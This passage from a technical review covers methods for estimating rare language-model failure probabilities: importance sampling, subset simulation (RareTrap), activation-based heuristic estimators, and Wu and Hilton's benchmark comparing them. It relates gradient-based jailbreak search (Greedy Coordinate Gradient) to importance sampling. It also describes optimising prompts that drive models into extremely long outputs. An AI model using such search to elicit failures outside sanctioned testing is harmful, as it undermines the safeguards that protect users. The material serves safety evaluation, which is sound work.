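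The chosen temperatures ranged from 0.3 to 5 for ITGIS and from 0.67 to 3.34 for MHIS. On random hexadecimal strings, the best temperature for MHIS was 0.67 for all three models, while the best for ITGIS rose from 1 for the one-layer model to 1.5 for the two-layer model and 5 for the four-layer model. A temperature of 5 keeps the proposal close to p, which suggests that the averaged gradients helped little on the four-layer model. This fits Wu and Hilton's explanation that larger models are harder to approximate with a linear function and respond more to combinations of tokens.

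Tuning is harder for a real failure. Wu and Hilton could estimate the probabilities of the 100 tuning tokens by brute force and had reason to expect one output token to behave much like another. A tester who wants to know how often a model gives dangerous advice would first have to find similar but more common failures and measure their rates.

Each target also needs its own proposal, so covering the usual 256 target tokens for one model and input distribution takes about 17 million samples with ITGIS or about 25 million model calls with MHIS, whereas naive sampling can count every token in the same set of outputs.

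### From red-teaming to an estimate

The one-token changes in MHIS come from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which uses gradients to search for jailbreaks. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampling method if the tester can compute the importance weights. A red team already samples from a distribution under which failures are common, but it doesn't correct for how much more common they are than under p.

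The total probability that the search produces x, q(x), is usually hard to compute. A search that starts from a random input and keeps making the best available change could reach the same x from many starting points and by many routes, and computing q(x) would mean adding up the probabilities of all of them. Without q(x), finding a failing input proves only that P is at least p(x). MHIS avoids the sum by adding the acceptance step, which gives the walk a long-run distribution that is known up to a constant.

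Another solution is to have a language model write the test prompts, because the probability that it writes a given prompt is the product of its next-token probabilities. If several versions of a prompt count as the same input, the tester has to add up their probabilities. The tester also needs p(x), the prompt's probability under the input distribution, and a log of user queries doesn't give a probability for a prompt that nobody has sent. Wu and Hilton suggest using the output of a separate generative model as the input distribution, which would make p(x) computable too. Tokens would then no longer have to be independent, but ITGIS only works with independent tokens, and MHIS would need some changes.

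A developer can try to make a failure rarer by training the model to lower the failure's estimated probability. Wu and Hilton note that when the estimate comes from importance sampling, this is much the same as adversarial training. Unlike red-teaming alone, importance sampling gives a probability as well as a list of failures.

### Learning which word problems fail

ITGIS and MHIS need access to the model's gradients, and Wu and Hilton tested them only on failures that consist of a single token. Kim and colleagues avoid gradients by describing each input with a few parameters. They wrote nine templates for arithmetic problems, with placeholders for names, objects and numbers. Each template has about 100,000 versions, and p gives every version the same probability. The model answers each problem K times, and it fails if the most common answer is wrong or if there is a tie. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct,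 gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

The proposal q has an independent distribution for each placeholder. Among such proposals, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ideal proposal gives each value a probability equal to its share of all failures, so the cross-entropy method estimates these shares. It starts from p and runs for ten rounds. In each round it draws between 500 and 100,000 problems, computes the weighted share of failures in which each value appears, and moves q one tenth of the way towards those shares. After ten updates, the starting distribution still makes up 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of each placeholder's distribution, so every value keeps a nonzero probability. The final estimate uses samples from a defensive mixture of q and p.

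Kim and colleagues measured the saving as the number of problems that naive sampling needs, divided by the number that importance sampling needs for a confidence interval of the same width. The second number includes the problems used to learn q. The saving of 156 times comes from a single combination of model, template and K. With 10% of samples from p, the median saving over all 52 reported combinations is about 2.8 times, and only six exceed 10. These are some of the results at that setting:

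| Model and template | Responses per problem (K) | Failure rate | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fruit harvest | 4 | 0.87% | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fruit harvest | 8 | 0.13% | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fruit harvest | 16 | 0.095% | 156 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, popcorn | 16 | 2.6% | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, fish length | 4 | 0.15% | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, fish length | 16 | 0.061% | 16 |
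| gpt-oss-20b-low, juggler | 8 | 0.14% | 2.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b-low, juggler | 24 | 0.034% | 4.5 |

The saving depends on how tightly the failures cluster. Gemini's failures on the fruit-harvest template came mainly from one multiplication, 35 × 43. With eight responses per problem, about 81% of the failures involved the number 35, and the rest were scattered. With sixteen, the majority vote removed almost all of the scattered errors, and Kim and colleagues' figures imply that about 99% of the remaining failures involved 35. The failure rate fell by only a quarter, but the saving rose from 2.8 to 156. A small group of failures outside the region that q favours can dominate the variance, because each has a much larger weight than the failures inside it.

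A larger K also changes which failure rate is measured. A majority vote over sixteen responses fails at a different rate from the single response a user gets when asking once, and Kim and colleagues expect their method to be less effective for single responses. The method reduces the number of problems needed, but each problem in a sixteen-way vote still requires sixteen responses.

For the comparison, Kim and colleagues generated 16 to 40 responses to each problem in advance and drew from them repeatedly, so they could check their confidence intervals against an almost exact failure rate. Someone testing a new model would not have this check. The comparison also did not include failure rates low enough to make naive sampling hopeless. The paper's title refers to 99.999% reliability, or a failure rate of 0.001%, but the lowest rate the paper measures is 0.017%. Each template has about 100,000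 versions, so a single version that always fails is enough to produce a rate of 0.001%.

Even so, the method can distinguish between models that look equally good on an ordinary test. On the fish-length template with K = 16, the estimated failure rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b-low, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen. A test of a thousand questions would probably have shown at most one failure for each model.

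### Reaching a rare behaviour in stages

The cross-entropy method of Kim and colleagues cannot use a round without failures to improve its search. If the tester can measure how close a response came to failing, the search can start with milder cases. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to study two kinds of response that waste computing power, those of 20,000 tokens or more and those that repeat themselves almost entirely. Its method, RareTrap, needs only the text of each response, so it also works on models available only through a company's interface.

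RareTrap uses subset simulation, a relative of importance sampling that has no importance weights. It expresses a small probability as a product of larger ones, such as the chance that a response exceeds 1,000 tokens multiplied by the chance that a response of more than 1,000 tokens exceeds 20,000. RareTrap represents each prompt as a list of 200 numbers drawn from a normal distribution, so that it can explore prompts in small steps. A fixed random transformation converts the list into 40 points in the embedding space of a small "surrogate" model, where each token has a position. RareTrap then puts the token nearest to each point into the prompt. The prompts are mostly meaningless strings in a mixture of scripts.

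In one run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, RareTrap first drew 1,000 prompts, and a tenth of the responses had at least 878 tokens. It kept the 100 prompts that produced them and started a random walk from each one, rejecting any step that led to a response below 878 tokens. This gave 900 new samples, which joined the original 100 to represent prompts whose responses reach that length. The longest tenth of these 1,000 responses had at least 1,719 tokens, which became the next threshold, and the following stage raised it to 8,118. In the last set of 1,000, about 335 responses reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of a response that long was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 3.35 × 10⁻⁴.

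The run took 3,700 evaluations, in which naive sampling would have found about one failure on average. Eshra and colleagues do not report how many evaluations RareTrap saves over naive sampling, but its design implies a rough upper limit. If all samples within a stage were independent, the estimate's relative error would be about 17%, and naive sampling would need about 100,000 evaluations, or 28 times as many, to match it. Successive steps of a walk are correlated, so the true saving is probably smaller. The saving should grow as failures become rarer, because for each tenfold drop in the failure probability, RareTrap needs only 900 more evaluations, while naive sampling needs ten times as many.

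Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on both behaviours, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on long responses only. Many failures were not rare. In 16 of the 40 open-weight cases, at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts triggered the behaviour, so RareTrap reported a naive estimate and stopped. All 200 prompts made Phi-4-reasoning exceed 20,000 tokens, whichever surrogate supplied them.

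The estimates also depend heavily on the choice of surrogate. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 produced overlong responses to 54.5% of prompts when it was its own surrogate, but to 0.93% when the surrogate was Qwen3-0.6B. Both figures can be correct, because changing the surrogate changes p. Eshra and colleagues present the results as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

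To check accuracy, they compared RareTrap with naive sampling in four cases, with five runs each. The average estimate fell within naive sampling's 95% confidence interval in all four cases. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these comparisons cover, so the rarest estimates remain unconfirmed.

Subset simulation can also stall when many responses receive the same score. With Qwen3-14B as its own surrogate and 100 numbers per prompt instead of 200, the length threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two consecutive stages. The run used 5,500 evaluations, and the paper gives no probability for it. Response length rises in small steps for most prompts, but to apply the method to harmful responses, a tester would need a score that distinguishes a near miss from a harmless answer.

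## Heuristic estimators: modelling a network's activations instead of searching for failures

When the failure is a single token, we can measure how close the model came to producing it on any input by subtracting the highest logit from the target token's logit. The difference is zero if the target token has the highest logit and negative otherwise. Ordinary inputs therefore provide some information about the failure even though none of them causes it. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the logits or activations of ordinary inputs, then calculates the probability under that distribution that the target token has the highest logit.

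### A bell curve fitted to the logit gap

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), which Wu and Hilton intended as a simple baseline, uses only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the gap. If the gap followed a normal distribution, the target would win with probability

P̂ = Pr[N(μ, σ²) ≥ 0].

Suppose the mean gap μ is −10 and the standard deviation σ is 2. Zero is then five standard deviations above the mean, and the normal curve gives P̂ = 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. GLD needs far fewer than 65,536 samples to estimate μ and σ accurately, and none of them has to contain a failure.

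However, the result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A Student-t distribution is a bell curve with thicker tails than the normal, and its degrees of freedom, ν, control how thick they are. Scaled to the same mean and variance, a normal distribution and a Student-t distribution with ν = 5 both have about 95% of their probability within two standard deviations of the mean. Beyond five standard deviations on one side, the Student-t has about 2,300 times as much probability as the normal. A sample of 65,536 gaps would be enough to tell the two curves apart, but GLD uses only μ and σ.

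A sample of that size is too small to reveal a rare trigger. Suppose the mean gap is −14, the standard deviation is 2, and one input in a million contains a phrase that makes the target win. GLD would estimate a probability of 1.3 × 10⁻¹², almost 800,000 times too low. The sample would probably not include the phrase, and if it appeared once, it would change the mean by only 0.0002.

In their experiments, Wu and Hilton replaced the normal probability with a similar formula,

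P̂ = exp(−(aμ/(σ + ε))² + b) + c,

and chose the constants a, b, c and ε to fit the reference probabilities of the target tokens. This can correct an error in the tail that all the tokens share. But two tokens with the same μ and σ still receive the same estimate, even if only one of them has a trigger phrase.

### The presumption of independence

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) makes a different assumption, taken from *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022). If we know the probabilities of two events but nothing about how the events are related, our default estimate of the probability that both happen is the product of the two probabilities. We should revise that estimate if we later find a connection between the events.

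Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives a probability of 1/(ln N)² for a pair, or about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100. The two events are related, since x + 2 is odd whenever x is, and allowing for this and the other known connections raises the estimate by about 30%. Assuming independence for x and x + 1 gives the same initial estimate, but one of the two numbers is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

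A small logical circuit shows how the presumption of independence can fail inside a computation. Two gates each output 1 with probability 3/8, and a final gate outputs 1 if exactly one of them does. The two gates share an input and agree three times out of four, so the final gate outputs 1 with probability 25%. Treating them as independent would give 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 47%.

Christiano and colleagues want a general procedure that starts by assuming that quantities are independent and revises its estimate as it receives arguments about how they are related. They list six properties it should have, including that its estimates add up consistently and agree with anything already proved. They know of no procedure that has all six. QLD is much more limited. It assumes once that two parts of an activation are independent and cannot revise that assumption.

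### Recombining activations

The last step of a language model multiplies an activation by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, to produce the logits. In Wu and Hilton's models, the activation is a vector of 512 numbers and there are 48,262 logits. Whether the target token wins depends only on this vector. QLD therefore estimates how often the vector lands in the acceptance region, the set of activations for which the target has the highest logit. The method has six steps:

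1. Run the model on n inputs drawn from p and record the n activations.
2. Whiten the activations. Subtract their mean, then stretch and rotate the space so that every direction has variance 1 and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated.
3. Find the shortest vector in the acceptance region, and let d be its direction.
4. Split each whitened activation u into a part along d, called a, and the rest, called b.
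5. Pair every a with every b, which gives n² synthetic activations a + b.
6. Report the share of synthetic activations that fall in the acceptance region.

Whitening makes an activation's length measure how unusual it is. Raw length is a poor measure of this because some directions vary far more than others. If the activations followed a normal distribution, the shortest accepting vector after whitening would be the most likely activation that produces the target.

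To find it, QLD needs to satisfy 48,261 constraints, one for each token the target has to beat. The search repeatedly picks a violated constraint and moves the vector to the nearest point that satisfies it. Whenever all the constraints hold, it shrinks the vector by 1% and continues. Wu and Hilton found minor bugs in this routine after their experiments but did not expect them to matter. Parulekar and Liu fixed one that treated some satisfied constraints as violated, and report that QLD's results improved.

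With n = 65,536, step 5 gives about 4.3 billion synthetic activations, the same as the number of real inputs used to compute the reference probabilities. For any b, the values of a that make the target win form a single interval, so QLD can sort the a's and quickly look up how many fall inside it, instead of checking every activation. Most of the compute goes to the 65,536 model calls, and QLD can reuse the same activations for every target token.

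Suppose the target wins only if a and b both take unusual values, each of which occurs independently on one in 10,000 inputs. The true probability is then 10⁻⁸. A sample of 65,536 activations would contain about 6.6 suitable a's and 6.6 suitable b's, but almost certainly no activation with both. Pairing every sampled a with every sampled b gives 4.3 billion pairs. The target wins in about 43 of them, so the estimate is about 10⁻⁸. However, these 43 pairs reuse the same few values, so the relative error is about 57%, compared with about 15% for 43 independent failures.

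### Uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other

Whitening makes a and b uncorrelated, meaning that they have no linear relationship. They are therefore independent if the activations are jointly normal, but not necessarily otherwise.

Treating uncorrelated parts of an activation as independent can make an estimate far too low. Let a be a standard normal number, and let b equal a or −a with equal probability. Their correlation is zero, but they always have the same magnitude. If the model outputs the target when a + b exceeds 7, the true probability is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. Combining values of a and b from different activations treats them as independent and gives about 3.7 × 10⁻⁷, which is about 300 times too low.

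The estimate can also be too high. Suppose the pair (a, b) is uniformly distributed on a circle of radius √2. The parts are again uncorrelated with variance 1, but one can be large only when the other is small, so a + b never exceeds 2. If the target requires a sum above 2.5, its true probability is zero. Recombination removes the constraint, and about 4% of the synthetic pairs pass the threshold.

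Activations in real language models have heavy tails and a few dimensions with extreme values, and both can remain after whitening. Parulekar and Liu found that QLD mostly overestimates rare probabilities, especially the smallest ones.

### How much recombination can gain

Even when a and b are independent, QLD beats naive sampling only if the failure depends on both. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with two independent standard normal variables and three rules for when the target wins. They set the thresholds so that P is the same under each rule.

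| Target wins if | Samples needed for a reliably positive estimate | At P = 10⁻⁷ | At P = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a is large (no split) | about 1/P | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| a + b is large (even split) | about P^(−1/2) | 3,200 | 32,000 |
| a + 2b is large (1:2 split) | about P^(−5/9) | 7,700 | 100,000 |

These exponents follow from how slowly the largest value in a sample grows. Among n standard normal draws, the largest is about √(2 ln n). We can write the rule as αa + βb > z, with α² + β² = 1 so that the left side is standard normal. Naive sampling needs √(2 ln n) to reach z, which takes about 1/P samples. QLD can pair the largest a with the largest b, even if they come from different inputs, so it needs only (α + β)√(2 ln n) to reach z. This divides the required ln n by (α + β)², so QLD takes about P^(−1/(α+β)²) samples. The divisor is 1 with no split, 9/5 with a 1:2 split, and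 2 with an even split, the largest value possible.

Wu and Hilton's budget of 65,536 samples would be enough for an even split at P = 10⁻⁹, but not for a 1:2 split.

The choice of d matters because a has one dimension and b has 511, so for most directions b would almost entirely determine the outcome. The shortest accepting vector gives a direction with unusually strong influence, but that influence could be too strong. If the target had only one serious competitor, the acceptance region would be everything beyond a flat boundary, and the shortest accepting vector would be perpendicular to it. The outcome would then depend on a alone, and QLD would gain nothing. QLD's advantage comes from having many competing tokens, because b then affects how large a has to be.

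An uneven split increases sampling noise, which more samples can remove. The error from assuming independence remains however large n becomes, because QLD converges on the probability for recombined activations, not on P. To see which error dominated, Wu and Hilton ran QLD with many more than 65,536 samples. Its accuracy improved at first, then levelled off below that of the importance sampling methods. They concluded that the independence assumption was the main limit. A better way of splitting the activations might therefore help QLD, but drawing even more samples would not.

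### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Parulekar and Liu's method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), avoids recombining parts of different activations. It builds on adaptive multilevel splitting, a rare-event sampler much like RareTrap's subset simulation. Both raise a threshold in stages and multiply together the fractions of samples that pass each stage.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, had already used adaptive multilevel splitting on image classifiers. Their score measures how close an input comes to a failure, with failure at zero. In the main experiments, the sampler kept the best tenth of 10,000 inputs at each stage and refilled the set by random walks from them, until the score needed to survive a stage reached zero.

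Webb and colleagues first tested this on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had shown that the network could violate 172 of the 500 properties it should satisfy. The sampler found violations of all 172 and of none of the others, typically in about three seconds per property. Naive sampling took three minutes and ten billion samples per property, and missed eight of the rarest violations. On image classifiers given pictures with randomly changed pixels, the sampler's estimates matched those from naive sampling wherever failures were common enough for naive sampling to check.

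Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) also proved, in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, that the method's estimate is unbiased if the sampler replaces discarded samples with exact draws from the distribution above the threshold. A random walk of limited length only approximates such draws. Longer walks reduce this error, and Webb and colleagues found that longer walks mattered most for the rarest failures.

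The random walk needs small steps, which are easy to take with pixel values but not with text, where the smallest change replaces a whole token. GA-AMLS therefore moves through activations instead of inputs.

### GA-AMLS: a sampler on a fitted distribution

GA-AMLS starts with 65,536 activations from ordinary inputs, taken just before the final LayerNorm, which rescales each activation before the unembedding matrix. Working before this step means the rescaling doesn't constrain the sampler's moves. GA-AMLS whitens the activations and models each of the 512 coordinates as an independent Student-t variable with ν = 5. An activation's score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the target becomes the top token when the score reaches zero.

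The sampler begins with 2,000 of the recorded activations. At each level it sets a threshold from their current scores, discards the activations below it and copies survivors to replace them. It then moves every activation through 900 steps. Each step proposes

u′ = u + h∇log π(u) + √(2h) ξ,

where π is the fitted distribution, h is the step size and ξ is random noise from a normal distribution. If the new score is below the threshold, the sampler rejects the step. Otherwise, it applies a Metropolis–Hastings test, as MHIS does, so that the walk follows π above the threshold.

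The gradient in this formula pulls activations back towards values that are common under π, not towards the target token. The rising thresholds push them towards the target. For a Student-t coordinate with ν = 5, the gradient is −6u/(5 + u²). At u = 1 the pull has strength 1, the same as for a normal distribution. At u = 10 it has fallen to 0.57, while a normal distribution would pull with strength 10. Extreme activations are therefore much easier to reach under the Student-t model.

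GA-AMLS samples from a heuristic model, π. Even with perfect sampling, its estimate converges on the probability that the target wins under π, which equals P only if π is accurate in the region where the target wins. In Webb and colleagues' experiments, every failure the sampler found was a real input, whereas GA-AMLS finds activations that may not be produced by any text. Finding them therefore doesn't prove that the model can fail, and Markov's inequality doesn't give a lower bound on P from the estimate.

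The method also still assumes independence. QLD treats one direction as independent of the rest but takes the other 511 dimensions together from a real activation, which preserves any dependence among them, while GA-AMLS treats all 512 coordinates as independent of one another. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge this but argue that their method makes the assumption explicit and lets users replace the fitted distribution with a better one.

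GA-AMLS is also slower. On the two-layer model, it took a median of 408 seconds per estimate, compared with 132 for MHIS, 72 for ITGIS and 1.3 for QLD. The figures for QLD and GA-AMLS exclude the time spent collecting activations, which are shared across all target tokens.

### How the assumed tails change the estimate

Some GA-AMLS estimates were far too low, and Parulekar and Liu checked whether the sampler was the cause. They repeated the estimation five times for each of 264 combinations of token, model and input distribution. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the error, measured in orders of magnitude, so random variation between runs could not explain the low estimates. In the runs they examined, the scores also stopped depending on earlier steps within about 9 to 13 steps, far fewer than the 900 steps at each level. The sampler could still have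 missed a separate group of accepting activations, but these checks suggest that the fitted distribution is the larger problem.

To test this, Parulekar and Liu varied the assumed tails for 12 target tokens on the two-layer model, with random hexadecimal strings as inputs. They counted how often GA-AMLS gave an estimate at least 1,000 times too low:

| Assumed distribution of each coordinate | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
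|---|---|
| Student-t, ν = 3 (thickest tails) | about 0% |
| Student-t, ν = 5 (the default) | 8% |
| Student-t, ν = 10 | 50% |
| Normal | 92% |

With only 12 tokens, 8% is a single token, but the difference between the first and last rows is too large to be sampling error. The choice of tails mattered much less for English words and for Python tokens ending in a colon. A developer who tested only those inputs might have concluded that a normal distribution was good enough.

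The test counts only severe underestimates, so the table does not show that ν = 3 is the best choice. A distribution with much thicker tails than it should have would also score 0%, but its estimates would be far too high. Parulekar and Liu describe ν = 5 as a compromise reached by tuning, not as a value that should work everywhere.

The variance may have changed between the rows along with the tail thickness. A Student-t variable with a scale of 1, the setting in the paper's pseudocode, has variance ν/(ν − 2). If the scale stayed at 1 throughout the test, the variance of each coordinate fell from 3 at ν = 3 to 1.67, 1.25 and then 1 for the normal distribution. This could matter a great deal, because the score depends on many coordinates, and a sum of many independent variables is close to normal even when each has thick tails. A normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 exceeds 6 with probability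 about 10⁻⁹. Raising the variance to 1.67 increases that probability more than a thousandfold, to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, without changing the shape of the tail.

Parulekar and Liu also tried a joint Student-t distribution, under which many coordinates tend to be extreme on the same input. With ν = 5, this eliminated the one severe underestimate on the hexadecimal strings. The result is consistent with some of the error being caused by treating the coordinates as independent, but it comes from one token and one run.

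To choose between the Student-t and the normal distribution, they compared estimates for tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, the same range that Wu and Hilton used to tune ITGIS and MHIS. The 65,536 recorded activations are unlikely to include an example of a token with probability 10⁻⁹, so there are too few to confirm that the fit remains good that far into the tail.

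## The main experiment: importance sampling against heuristic estimators on small transformers

Wu and Hilton presented their comparison of ITGIS, MHIS, QLD and GLD at ICLR 2025. They used all four methods to estimate the probabilities of the same rare tokens, with roughly the same number of model calls, and measured the errors by comparing the estimates with brute-force measurements.

### Models, inputs and target tokens

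The three models are transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and Python code. Wu and Hilton paired each model with eight input distributions, for 24 settings in total. Every distribution draws each token independently. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters such as "aa5acbf6aad4688". Another starts with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continues with random capital letters and punctuation. A third joins English words at random, as in "School not found from cm an in one to shooting everyone". The rest include Python tokens, Spanish tokens and a prompt that shows a pattern through examples.

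They developed the methods on four distributions of code or code-like strings and ran them on the other four only after the designs were final. A method that worked only because of a quirk of code would have done worse on the English and Spanish inputs.

The reference probabilities come from running the model on 2³² random inputs in each setting and counting how often each token had the highest logit. The 24 settings took about 100 billion model runs in total. The targets in each setting are 256 tokens picked at random from those with reference probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Hexadecimal strings had only 159 such tokens on the two-layer model and 135 on the four-layer model, so the whole benchmark has 5,926 targets. The lower limit of 10⁻⁹ is close to the smallest probability that the reference runs can measure, because a token that rare has the highest logit in only about four of the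 2³² runs.

Each method had a budget of about 65,536 model calls per target. The reference probabilities took 65,536 times as many.

### The Itakura–Saito loss

Ordinary squared error is a poor way to score such small numbers. If a token has probability 10⁻⁹ and the estimate is 10⁻⁶, the squared error is about 10⁻¹². An estimate only 10% off for a token with probability 10⁻⁵ has the same squared error, even though the first estimate is a thousand times too high. Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss,

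loss = P/P̂ − ln(P/P̂) − 1,

which depends only on the ratio between the true probability and the estimate. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise.

| Size of the error | Loss if the estimate is too low | Loss if the estimate is too high |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 10 times | 6.70 | 1.40 |
| 100 times | 94.4 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 times | 992 | 5.91 |

The loss grows in proportion to the error for large underestimates, where the term P/P̂ dominates, but only logarithmically for large overestimates. Among 256 targets, a single hundredfold underestimate adds 0.37 to the average loss, while a hundredfold overestimate adds 0.014.

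The Itakura–Saito loss is also a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster who is unsure of P minimizes expected loss by reporting the mean of the possible values. If P is equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹, the best report is 5 × 10⁻⁶, which correctly predicts the average number of failures. Squared error in log-space, (ln P − ln P̂)², is not a proper scoring rule, and the best report under it would be 10⁻⁷, which is 50 times lower.

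### The calibration fit

An estimate of zero makes P/P̂ infinite, so one zero estimate is enough to make a method's average loss infinite. Zeros were common in the experiment, especially from the importance sampling methods. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each output x with

a·x^c + b

before scoring it. They chose a, b and c separately for each method and input distribution, to give the lowest loss. To keep a target's own reference probability from influencing its score, they used leave-one-out cross-validation. They fitted the constants on all the other targets, applied them to the remaining one, and repeated this for every target.

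The constant a corrects estimates that are all too high or too low by the same factor. The exponent c stretches or compresses the differences between estimates on a logarithmic scale. The constant b sets a floor, which keeps the loss finite because an estimate of zero becomes b.

A method that always returned zero would receive the same score as the best constant, since the fit would turn all its outputs into b. The best constant is the mean of the reference probabilities. If the targets were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, this mean would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ and its loss would be 2.39. In the experiment, the constant's loss, which is the baseline to beat, was between 2.49 and 2.62, depending on the model.

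The fit removes some kinds of error completely. A method whose estimates were always a thousand times too low would score perfectly, because a = 1,000 corrects them all. The floor b also hides severe underestimates. If P is 10⁻⁸ and the raw estimate is 10⁻¹⁵, the loss without the fit is about 10 million. With b = 10⁻⁸, it is almost zero. The scores therefore mainly measure how well a method distinguishes more common targets from rarer ones, and depend much less on how close its raw estimates are. Markov's inequality gives a lower bound on P from ITGIS's raw estimates, but this bound does not carry over to the fitted values.

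Parulekar and Liu object that the fit changes the estimates using reference probabilities, which a developer who needs an estimator won't have. Any benchmark needs reference probabilities to score the estimates, but using them only for scoring is a weaker requirement. A developer could fit the constants on more common outputs, whose probabilities naive sampling can measure, but the floor b would not transfer well. A value that suits outputs with probabilities near 10⁻⁴ would be 10,000 times too high for an output at 10⁻⁸.

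### The scores

The table gives each method's loss after the fit, averaged over the eight input distributions. Lower is better.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance sampling methods did better than QLD on every model, and QLD did better than GLD. On the four-layer model, the loss was 44% lower than the constant's with MHIS, 27% lower with ITGIS and 18% lower with QLD.

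Even the best of these scores corresponds to large errors. If a method's errors after the fit roughly follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the loss is half their variance. A loss of 1.48 then means that estimates are typically off by a factor of 5.6, and QLD's loss of 2.16 means a factor of 8. That is accurate enough to distinguish 10⁻⁶ from 10⁻⁹, but often not enough to tell which of two models fails more often when their failure rates differ by a factor of three.

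GLD's small lead over the constant is weak evidence that GLD works at all. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary of the experiment, treats the constant's score as that of naive sampling, because naive sampling almost always returns zero at this budget. But naive sampling would sometimes find one of the more common targets. With targets spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 6% of them would appear at least once in 65,536 samples. Raising the estimates for those targets alone would lower the average loss by about 0.14. GLD beat the constant by between 0.09 and 0.14, so it may be no better than real naive sampling. QLD beat the constant by between 0.46 and 0.79, which is too much to explain this way.

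Results varied widely between input distributions, so a few of them could dominate the average loss and make it misleading. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the project, Hilton (2025) suggests that some distributions may be much harder than others. Comparing the methods within each setting removes this difference in difficulty. QLD beat both ITGIS and MHIS in only one of the 24 settings, the Spanish inputs on the one-layer model. The settings share three similar models, so they are not independent experiments, but the result clearly doesn't depend on a few unusual distributions.

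Wu and Hilton also scored the methods by squared error in log-space, which gives a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate the same loss. By this measure, QLD did not beat both sampling methods in any of the 24 settings, so the asymmetry of the Itakura–Saito loss doesn't explain the importance sampling methods' lead. The calibration fit could still explain part of it. This check can't rule that out, because the logarithm of zero is undefined and the log-space scores therefore also require a fit.

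### Why MHIS overtakes ITGIS

ITGIS had the lowest loss on the one-layer model, but its loss rose from 1.37 to 1.92 as the models grew. MHIS's loss hardly changed between one and two layers, and it had its lowest loss on the largest model. The Alignment Research Center attributes this to combinations of tokens, which ITGIS misses because it scores each token separately. Such combinations probably matter more in larger models, which are also harder to approximate with a linear function. In a deeper network, later layers can respond to combinations that earlier layers have computed.

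MHIS scores the whole input, so it uses the linear approximation only to propose the next step of its random walk. A poor proposal wastes a step, but the walk still moves towards inputs with a high target logit.

On the one-layer model, where the linear approximation is presumably better, the correlated samples and estimated constant of MHIS are more of a handicap.

The best temperatures for ITGIS on hexadecimal strings also fit this explanation, but the experiment did not test it directly. The evidence is a trend over three models, and the two methods are only 0.05 apart on the two-layer model. MHIS also made 50% more model calls than ITGIS, counting the burn-in. The extra calls can't account for the whole pattern, because MHIS also had them on the one-layer model and still did worse.

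### Whether the budgets were fair

With the same budget of 65,536 model calls per target, the methods use different amounts of compute. QLD and GLD collect one set of activations and reuse it for every target in a setting. ITGIS and MHIS draw new samples for each target and also need a backward pass to compute gradients, which typically takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass.

According to figures from Parulekar and Liu, running the two-layer model forwards on 65,536 inputs takes about 2.3 × 10¹³ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. ITGIS also runs backward passes, so it needs about 6.9 × 10¹³ operations per target. QLD needs the forward runs plus 3.3 × 10¹² operations per target to recombine the activations. For one target, ITGIS therefore needs about 2.6 times as many operations as QLD. For 256 targets, QLD uses the same forward runs for all of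 them, so ITGIS needs about 20 times as many operations per target.

The unequal budgets make QLD look less efficient than it is, but a larger budget would not necessarily have put it in first place. More samples would reduce its sampling noise, but not the bias from its independence assumption.

The comparison is arguably more unfair to naive sampling, because each sampled output can count towards all 256 targets in a setting at once. With the 17 million model calls that ITGIS used for those targets, naive sampling would have produced a token with probability 10⁻⁶ about 17 times, and one with probability 10⁻⁷ once or twice. For targets spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, this would give a loss of about 0.4 after the fit, far below ITGIS's best loss of 1.37. Naive sampling would therefore be the better way to estimate the probabilities of hundreds of different tokens in this range. The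 budget per target is the right measure for a developer who is worried about one particular failure, which is the case that motivates the research.

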